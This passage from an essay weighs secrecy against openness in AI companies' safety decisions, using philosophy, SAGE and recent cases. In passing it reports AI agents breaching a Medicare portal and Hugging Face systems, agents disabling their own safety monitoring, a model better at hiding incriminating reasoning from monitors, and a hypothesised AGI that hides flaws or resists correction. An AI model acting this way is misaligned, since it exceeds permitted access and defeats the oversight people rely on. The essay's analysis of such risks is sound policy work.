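| Release dates and unpublished technical methods | Rival developers | Until release or independent discovery |

Publishing a company's values, priorities, thresholds and the names of its decision-makers seldom helps an attacker. An attacker can't do much with the knowledge that a company would accept a two-month delay to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious attack, or that it worries more about infrastructure than about fraud. But the people who would suffer from the attack could object that the company had the balance wrong. Likewise, if a company publicly promises to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help with sabotage,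 a regulator can check whether it kept the promise. The exception is a threshold that somebody could deliberately stay below, such as the number of suspicious requests that triggers an account review.

The record of the water-plant meeting contains both kinds of material, often in the same sentence. The company could black out the requests that worked, the control system they concerned and the measured gaps in the filter. An attacker who read the rest would learn that one person had doubted the filter, which he would probably have assumed. A security researcher could see that somebody had asked who measured the filter, and press the company for an answer.

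## What errors and abuses does secrecy leave uncorrected?

If the company published nothing about the water-plant meeting, only the six people who attended could question the filter's figures, and the chief executive could end that discussion whenever he liked. Opponents of secrecy argue that both mistakes and misconduct last longer under those conditions.

### Bentham's watching public

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) worried mainly about misconduct. He assumed that officials, like everyone else, pursue their own pleasure, so they will serve themselves if nobody can see them doing it. He called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" in a passage that the quotation site WIST traces to his essay "On Publicity".

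Bentham's remedy was what he called the Public Opinion Tribunal. Tyler explains in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* that it consisted of anyone in the world who took an interest in what officials did, and was not a real court. Its only immediate power was publicity, though members who were voters could also remove officials from office. Bentham wanted officials to have a legal duty to produce the information the public needed. This duty matters because a right to see records is worth little if nobody keeps them, as happened when the British ministers deleted their messages.

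Bentham accepted an exception for national security, but wanted independent scrutiny to check that officials weren't using it to hide oppression. An AI company could misuse the idea of an information hazard, meaning information that is dangerous to publish, in the same way. Requests that get past its safety filter really are information hazards, but the company could use the same label to hide that the chief executive ignored his head of safety, so somebody independent would have to read what the company had blacked out.

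Bentham's scheme fits governments better than companies, because the public can't vote a chief executive out. People can stop buying the company's products or ask legislators to act, but both take longer and may not work.

### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that intends to absorb a small one that divides its territory. The large state can't admit this intention, because the smaller states would unite against it. Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign that the policy was unjust.

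But some good plans also fail once people know about them. *Publicity* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a police raid on a mafia. If the police announced the date, the gangsters would hide, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. One solution is to test whether the general rule can be made public, instead of the particular plan. The police can openly say that they keep the dates of raids secret without spoiling the next raid. The entry treats some refusals under freedom-of-information laws similarly. An agency may refuse even to confirm that a document exists, provided that the public can debate the grounds for refusal and somebody checks how the agency uses them.

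An AI company could likewise announce that it doesn't publish weaknesses that attackers can still exploit. But if its real rule were to overrule the head of safety whenever a competitor was about to release a similar product, it could hardly announce that without alarming its customers and inviting regulation. By Kant's test, this counts against the rule.

Passing Kant's test proves much less than failing it. His own examples imply that a ruler strong enough to ignore resistance could publish almost any rule and still pass, and so could a company that nobody could stop. It is also unclear whose reaction counts. Kant seems to have had an ideally rational public in mind, but his examples depend on how real opponents would respond, and a real public might misunderstand a sensible rule and reject it.

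Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right. An occasional lie might do good, but if everybody heard that lying was sometimes acceptable, people would lie too much. He added that this opinion should itself be kept comparatively secret. A company could similarly justify hiding a small risk by arguing that admitting it would make other companies careless about large ones. The company might be right, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from one protecting itself, and keeping the justification secret too, as Sidgwick advised, would remove the scrutiny that Bentham wanted.

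### Does secrecy do more harm the longer it lasts?

Secrecy can also damage a project whose members are all honest, as Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness*. He was writing about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, where openness helps both sides and the question is which side it helps more.

Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for prestige, politics or money. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political battle in scientific jargon, and the stronger side wins. For example, if somebody mistyped the filter's success rate, a colleague would fix it. But if the chief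 executive had already quoted the figure to investors, an engineer who doubted it would need allies, and secrecy would prevent her from finding any outside the company.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts an organization gradually. People notice a colleague using it to hide waste or defeat a rival agency, see that he goes unpunished, and do the same. Because these abuses take time to spread, a new organization can work well in secret during an emergency. His example was the scientific bodies the United States created at the start of the Second World War, whose recruits may have had little tolerance for such abuses. He was convinced that the war would have gone quite differently if the country had entered it with an old and corrupted secrecy system.

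The essay offers little evidence for this, and Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him are biased towards openness because publication advances their careers. His best example comes from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians without access to the agency's secrets, partly because it would show other countries that their codes were insecure. If so, those countries' secret agencies must have missed things that a few outsiders could find, and Kantrowitz asked whether the NSA might have too. There is also evidence on the other side, since the NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

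The main reply to Kantrowitz is that the harm from secrecy may stay constant rather than grow. By the 1980s, the NSA and the big defence contractors had worked in secret for decades, and they weren't obviously worse at their work than in the 1950s. Private companies also routinely develop products in secret without declining. These comparisons are hard to interpret, because budgets grew too and nobody knows how the same organizations would have done in the open.

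Whether the harm from secrecy stays constant or grows makes a large difference over time. Suppose that secrecy brings a project a benefit of 10 units a year. If it also does 4 units of harm every year, the project gains 6 units a year for as long as it lasts. If the harm starts at 2 units and grows by 2 each year, the net gain falls to zero in year five, and by the end of year nine the losses have cancelled all the earlier gains.

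Nobody has demonstrated the decay that Kantrowitz described, so it is safer to assume that secrecy does steady harm. Even steady harm could be too much when a company is making a decision it can't reverse. Ordinary commercial secrecy is also a poor guide, because customers soon discover that a product doesn't work, whereas a flaw in a safety filter may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it to attack a water plant. If Kantrowitz was right, a young AI company's good record would be weak evidence of how it will behave in ten years.

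Kantrowitz proposed a remedy that would let the secret projects stay secret. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American missile shield, depended on telling warheads from decoys. He agreed that decoy designs should stay secret, but wanted people with no connection to the classified work to do unclassified research on the underlying science, so that the public had a basis for judging the plan. In AI, outside researchers could use their own models to study how filters of this general kind fail, without seeing the company's filter or its minutes.

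### Why outsiders catch mistakes

Outside reviewers increase the number of people looking for flaws, and they may notice different things than insiders do. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw, the probability that at least one of n reviewers spots it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 67% for five reviewers and 89% for ten.

Now suppose that the reviewers all trained in the same place and share an assumption, such as that attackers will write in English. There is a 50% chance that this assumption hides the flaw from all of them. If it doesn't, each reviewer has a 40% chance of spotting the flaw, so a single reviewer still has a 20% chance overall. The probability that at least one of n reviewers spots it is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ), which can never exceed 50%. In the last column, half the reviewers come from each of two schools of thought, whose blind spots are independent.

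| Reviewers | Independent | One shared blind spot | Two schools with different blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 36% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 71% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

Ten reviewers from two schools of thought are better at finding mistakes than a hundred from one. A company that wants to find its mistakes should therefore care more about whether any of its reviewers think differently from its own staff than about how many reviewers it has.

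A reviewer must also be willing to report what she finds. An insider who knows the system well might notice 40% of its flaws. If she presses only a quarter of those against her manager's wishes, she reports 10% of all flaws, half as many as an outsider who notices 20% and reports them all. This advantage of openness is separate from the discipline effect because it doesn't require insiders to behave differently.

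Outsiders raise false alarms too. If each has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound plan, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will object, and a more than 99% chance that at least one of a hundred will. When the whole world can read a plan, the existence of critics is therefore very little evidence that it is flawed. Outside review works best when somebody can easily check an objection. The company could settle a complaint about the filter's success rate by measuring it again, but no measurement would settle whether a two-month delay was worth the lost business.

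### A few dozen people judging a very capable AI

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in the most dangerous decision he could foresee, which was how a company might build AGI. He defined AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash and of competitors, while using it to build still more capable systems.

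During that time, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that this group believed was aligned, because some failures lead a system to hide the problem or resist correction, and a hurried project should expect at least a few such failures. Even if the system were aligned, the group could use it to seize power or to avoid being tried for reckless decisions it had already made. Bentham feared something similar from unwatched officials.

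He once opposed openness in AGI development because he thought it would intensify the race between developers. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

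Kokotajlo wanted companies to report their best internal test results, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to their systems, and publish their argument that the systems were safe. He also wanted employees to be free to criticise that argument in public without permission. He didn't propose publishing the systems themselves. He expected these measures to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, though he conceded that the same small group would still make the decisions.

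The assumption that companies would keep such a system secret is less certain now that Anthropic has described Claude Mythos Preview in detail while withholding it. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay also argued that progress is predictable enough for outsiders to guess what a leading company has. But outsiders can know that a system exists without being able to examine it.

The premise about numbers is weaker than it looks, because two dozen independent reviewers who each had a 20% chance of spotting a flaw would all miss it only about once in 200 times. But Kokotajlo's few dozen would not be independent, since they would share an employer, a deadline and probably a set of methods. Outsiders might share the methods too. If a system behaved well whenever it detected a test, 10,000 researchers running similar tests would all see it behave well. Giving outsiders access would help only if some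 of them tried something the company hadn't, such as examining the system's internal workings.

Other commenters doubted his claim that openness would add little to the race. One argued that test results and outside access would show competitors which research directions work, help them attract investment and let them train their own models on the system's outputs. Another replied that this explains why no company would want to go first, and suggested asking instead what would happen if every company had to follow the same rule. The answer depends partly on whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind, which nobody in the exchange could say.

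Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident in his argument, and "probably" does seem too strong for a prediction about a kind of system nobody had built. There is better support for the more modest claim that a small group of people who think alike and have a stake in the answer will miss mistakes that a more varied group would catch.

### What outsiders corrected at SAGE

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the British government during the Covid pandemic. In the first months of 2020, the government did not publish SAGE's minutes or the names of its members. In late April, the Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. The government published a list of participants in early May and the minutes of past meetings at the end of that month.

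Outsiders could then ask whether a political adviser had influenced the scientists, but the minutes couldn't settle this because they didn't record who had argued what. Outsiders could also see a serious mistake. On 16 March, SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five or six days. A week later, it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. Over two weeks, the slower rate multiplies cases by about six and the faster rate by about 16. But SAGE had corrected this figure itself, in private, two months before outsiders could read the minutes. If they had seen its reasoning in mid-March, they might have objected a few days sooner, when a few days mattered a great deal, but nobody can show that they would have.

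Outsiders had a clearer success that autumn. On 31 October, officials arguing for a second lockdown in England showed a projection of up to 4,000 deaths a day. Researchers at Oxford pointed out that the projection was weeks old and already far above the real number of deaths, but the lockdown went ahead.

Outside critics could be wrong too. Imperial College London released the code behind one of the most influential models that spring, and some software engineers called it too unreliable to use. Stephen Eglen, a researcher at Cambridge, then ran the code and reproduced its main results.

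In both episodes, outsiders checked forecasts and code, and they didn't need the minutes of a discussion to do so. SAGE is therefore better evidence for publishing the material advisers rely on than for publishing their deliberations. Its members could also soon check their estimates against the course of the epidemic, whereas an AI company may wait years to learn whether it was right about a filter.

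### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the models, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

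Safety advocates objected within days. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and said the draft arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than under existing law. He also feared that passing it would prevent stronger rules later. By 20 October, Anthropic was "on the defensive" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). The company admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

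So four days of publicity led to a promise to correct a mistake that had survived the company's own drafting. That doesn't show the mistake would have survived in secret. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices working on these issues. Lawyers in those offices might well have caught the imprecise clause, since bills normally go through many private revisions before introduction.

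In Kantrowitz's terms, imprecise wording is an ordinary error, which a company can easily admit. If the critics were right, the high bar for blocking a model was a cherished error, because it protected Anthropic's freedom to release its products. Publicity had achieved much less on the bar than on the wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino's statement addressed specific, marginal concerns without acknowledging the central problem. But the critics may have been wrong about the bar. A government with broad power to block models could block safe ones or punish a company it disliked. Whether 50 casualties is the right threshold is partly a question of values, so outside reviewers can't settle it by running a test.

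The leak may also have harmed the critics' cause. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything that Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law, so opponents of regulation learned how little the company was prepared to ask for. But congressional offices already had that information, and Mowshowitz argued that a circulated draft anchors whatever follows. Without the leak, the draft would have had that effect before the people who wanted a stronger law knew about it.

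## How much should AI companies reveal about their safety decisions?

Outsiders could object to Anthropic's draft bill only because somebody leaked it. Frontier developers are usually more willing to publish information about their model releases. They publish a general procedure beforehand and test results with some reasons afterwards, but they keep the argument that connects the two private. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much of that argument an outsider can reconstruct.

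### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a new model for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The group then reads a report on the safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.

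The group advises, but the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leadership may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate, but a report doesn't automatically stop a release.

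If the six people at the water-plant meeting had followed this procedure, the head of safety could still have lost, but she would have left a written record of her argument. The table shows who would be entitled to see it.

| Part of the decision | Does OpenAI promise to record it? | Can employees ask for it? | Does OpenAI promise to publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Yes | A summary | Yes, with redactions |
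| The group's recommendation | Yes | A summary | No |
| The group's reasoning | Yes | No explicit promise | No |
| The company's reasons for release | No explicit promise | No explicit promise | Yes, with redactions |
| Disagreement, rejected options, commercial pressure | No explicit promise | No explicit promise | No |

OpenAI may redact what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property, and it may withhold highly sensitive information from employees. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, noted that the framework doesn't name the group's members either. The members therefore have little to fear from the public and more to fear from the chief executive, who can decline to reappoint them.

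### Four weeks in August

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, at first to a limited group of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

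OpenAI published a great deal about the tests of GPT-6 Astra, including unflattering results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official version in another 12, while experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or direction. It was better than its predecessor at respecting security limits, but also better at hiding incriminating thoughts from the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI withheld the browser's name because the flaws might still be unpatched, and that kind of information hazard justifies a redaction.

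The published procedure also raised a question that the test results couldn't answer. For a model at the Critical threshold, the framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused a significant number of Astra workloads and continued others that met its new security requirements. OpenAI promised in the same post to revise the framework.

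OpenAI's partial pause may have been consistent with the rule. If the company had already specified a Critical standard internally, it did not have to halt everything. But a member of the advisory group might have argued that a partial pause broke the company's promise, and outsiders cannot find out whether anyone did.

The system card doesn't make clear what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended. OpenAI describes the section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation" and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The group probably recommended release, as most readers will assume, but this description would be equally accurate if the group had asked for another month of testing.

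Commercial pressure is even harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI disclosed that the new security work had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. It didn't say what a longer delay would have cost, or whether anyone raised that question. In the same month, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its preparedness team among other teams while streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team.

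OpenAI corrected some of what it did publish. Six days after the release, it revised the system card's account of its alignment tests, listed more of the tests' limitations and removed a chart it thought confusing. It later corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. The change log doesn't record who noticed these problems. Far fewer readers could have caught a mistake in the advisory group's reasoning.

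### How other companies compare

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to go ahead. If they decided to go ahead, they had to show the board their decision and the feedback they had received from inside and outside the company, so the board would see any objections without having to ask for them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and began publishing periodic risk reports.

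The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework left approval to internal bodies such as an AGI safety council, so readers could not tell which person would make the final decision. Google DeepMind (2025) later described an assessment that ends in an explicit judgement on whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added a new tier of capability levels to track.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve companies' published frameworks more systematically. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and reasons for each score. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

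The largest gap was in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision. Only Anthropic described a role similar to an executive risk officer in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

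These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may be more or less careful than what they do. The benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, and companies can fairly object that aviation wrote its rules after decades of accidents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a company could quickly fix the unclear authority they complain about. OpenAI has largely done so, although its text makes clear that the advisers can't stop a release.

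Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why, and that several measure risk relative to competitors. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's, and that it publicly acknowledges the change. This is one of the few cases in which a company has promised to reveal that competition affected a safety decision. The promise doesn't cover the more ordinary case in which a rival's launch date makes decision-makers impatient.

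### Models that companies use themselves

Developers use their newest models to write code, generate training data and test other models, so a model can affect safety before anyone outside the company has heard of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that companies disclose details of these uses, including how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tested the models' ability to fool their monitors, and roughly how many employees have access.

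Companies have reasonable objections to parts of this list. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors would learn its strategy and might hurry to do the same. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Running difficult benchmarks every few months is expensive. And a company that admitted to letting a model work unsupervised for days might face bad publicity or a regulator's questions.

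For most of these objections, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality. Companies could release information about a new model after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't fully answer the last objection, because a regulator might be alarmed by what it reads in private. That possibility is a weak reason to withhold the information from the regulator.

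Their paper argues about the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure but doesn't measure its effects. In its best example, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. He could do this because Anthropic gave him access, so the case supports showing safeguards to a few capable outsiders more than publishing them. OpenAI began a similar arrangement with METR and three other groups in November 2026, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for talking to employees and resolving disputes.

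OpenAI already reveals some of the information on the list. For example, it has disclosed that Astra had to pass alignment tests that could block its use, and then go through a period of restricted deployment, before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. But even this long list doesn't cover whether anyone inside a company objected to deploying a model. The governance questions concern prohibited uses, access, monitoring and how practices are reviewed, and a company could answer all of them without mentioning any disagreement.

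### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure. Three months before the state enacted it, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described "systemic opacity" in the AI industry and recommended public reporting, outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. New York and Illinois later passed their own laws. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

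| Rule | What the public gets | What goes to officials or auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The safety framework, including how it covers internal use, and a report on each new frontier model | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The safety framework | Critical incidents within 72 hours |
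| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Disclosures similar to those in the other two states | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk | The framework and model reports, including how the developer uses the model itself |

The New York rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required annual independent audits of these companies.

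None of the provisions in the table requires a company to reveal who objected to a release or what alternatives it rejected. Under SB 53, a company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the company cited security to hide something embarrassing.

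SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. That would help the head of safety if she thought the release could lead to a catastrophe. She might not qualify for protection if she only thought the filter's success rate was too high to believe.

A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets its legal duties in California and Europe. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It is unclear whether a regulator could enforce promises that appear only in the older document, such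 as the promise to record the advisory group's reasoning.

### The board that didn't explain itself

At OpenAI, only the board can overrule the chief executive on a release. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but giving no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Within five days, Altman was set to return and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

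The reasons for Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI came out slowly. In March 2024, the company published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, but not the review itself. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. Two months later, former director Helen Toner said on *The TED AI Show* that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If so, trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests, because directors need reliable information about safety to oversee it.

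In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that, while he was a director and the company's chief scientist, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Much of the memo's evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he acknowledged that he hadn't checked some of it with the other people involved.

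The directors had a reason for secrecy beforehand. Toner said they told almost nobody because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. But the secrecy also meant that nobody tested the memo's claims, and it left the directors with nothing to show the staff after they acted. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. A fuller explanation might not have changed their minds, because many owned shares whose value depended on the company staying together, and some of the evidence was second-hand.

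The episode matters for today's procedures because OpenAI still relies on its board as the last check. A board that reverses a release will need the cooperation of staff and investors who wanted it. Its position will be much stronger if it can publish a written objection from the advisory group, dated before the dispute began.

### Three months before Australia heard

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to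 Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

The delay has two possible explanations, which would call for different remedies. OpenAI may not have noticed the breach for weeks, which would mean its monitoring failed. In August, after agents in a separate test had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI conceded that it had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools. Alternatively, OpenAI may have noticed the breach quickly and chosen to wait, in which case its reasons matter more than the technical details of the breach.

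Trade secrets and staff candour are poor excuses for this kind of delay. OpenAI could have told the Australian government privately which system its agent had entered, without revealing how the agent worked or what staff had said in meetings. The government could then have secured the portal and checked for stolen data. Once a company has told a system's owner about a weakness, it may reasonably postpone a public announcement until the owner has fixed it.

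The American laws would probably not have closed this gap. SB 53 requires incident reports only for severe cases, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Those reports go to California's emergency services office, which has no duty to pass them to the Australian government, so even a report filed on time might not have reached it.

OpenAI's publication of its own failures still has some value. In October, the company described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Other developers can check their own systems for the same behaviour. But if a company that discloses failures suffers for it while quieter competitors don't, they will all learn to disclose less. Requiring all developers to report such failures would remove some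 of that disadvantage.

### What Anthropic's employees were said to think

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. The heads of AI at two rival companies said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

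Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

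Both accounts can be true, because some employees may hold a view that the company rejects. A firm that works on this question should want its staff to consider uncomfortable answers. "AI will end up making these decisions" is a forecast, "it should" is a value judgement, and "we are building it to do so" would be a plan. A reader who hears only that some employees hold a view can easily mistake one of these for another, and a rival has an incentive to encourage that mistake.

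Still, if many people at a leading developer thought that humans ought to give up control, the public should know, because it would have to live with the result. It could hardly rely on the company's official position to find out. A leak is a bad way to learn this because it shows neither how common the view is nor what colleagues said in reply. An anonymous staff survey with published results would show how common the view is without exposing anyone.

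No one has measured whether the episode made Anthropic's staff more guarded. It may have, since an employee who saw a half-formed opinion become a headline would plausibly hesitate before typing the next one. But people in charge readily blame disclosure for a loss of frankness, as British ministers have in their complaints about freedom of information. And if the story came from employees who spoke to reporters, they were evidently not silenced.

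### What more could companies publish?

Companies can justify withholding training methods, unreleased products and the allocation of computing power as trade secrets, but not the fact that the advisory group opposed a release. Security justifies hiding an unrepaired weakness, but not the debate about it.

Legal liability is a more awkward objection. If a company published that its head of safety had doubted the filter, anyone harmed by an attack would quote her in court. Company lawyers would expect this and advise everyone to write less. But a court can order a company to hand over its internal record anyway, and Sutskever's disappearing email shows that even a director's attempt to leave no record can end in sworn testimony. Publication would mostly add cases that victims would otherwise not have known to bring, which is an advantage from the victims' point of view.

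The most useful thing companies could add to their disclosures is whether their advisers objected to a release. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this one fact, but a hospital or water company deciding whether to rely on the model could learn a lot. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company considers 100 releases and its advisers object to ten. The chief executive goes ahead with two of those ten and with all of the other 90. Suppose also that a release causes serious harm 20% of the time if the advisers objected and 1% of the time if they didn't. Someone who knows only that the company released a model should put the risk at about 1.4%, which is (2 × 20% + 90 × 1%) / 92. Someone who also knows that the advisers objected should put it at 20%, about 14 times higher.

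The weakness of this proposal is that it could make the advisers less independent. At present a chief executive can overrule them quietly. If every objection became public, he would have a stronger motive to appoint people who don't object, and advisers who wanted another term would know that objecting could hurt their chances. They might then approve releases that they would have opposed in private, and publishing their recommendation would be worse than publishing nothing, because outsiders would trust it. A company that publishes its advisers' recommendations should therefore let the board appoint the advisers.

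Publishing the group's recommendation also discourages candour less than publishing each member's words. Newcomers at the Federal Reserve asked fewer questions when they expected outsiders to read what each of them had said. An advisory group could report its overall view and the main objection without naming anyone. Anonymity would protect members from the public and from future employers, but not from the chief executive, who would still know who had objected, as he does now.

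For the water-plant model, the company could announce that its advisers disagreed about whether the filter's measured success rate was reliable, that the chief executive released the model with the filter, and that he rejected a two-month delay partly because a competitor was about to launch. The head of product would probably object most to mentioning the competitor, and the public could not have learned about that reason from any safety test.

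## Should people working on AI safety argue about strategy in the open?

Much of the argument about AI safety strategy takes place outside company meetings. Researchers, funders, advocates and company employees disagree about which research to pay for, whether to work with the leading developers or against them, and whether to ask governments to halt AI progress. They argue partly on public forums such as LessWrong, where anyone can reply, and partly in shared documents, chat groups and invitation-only meetings.

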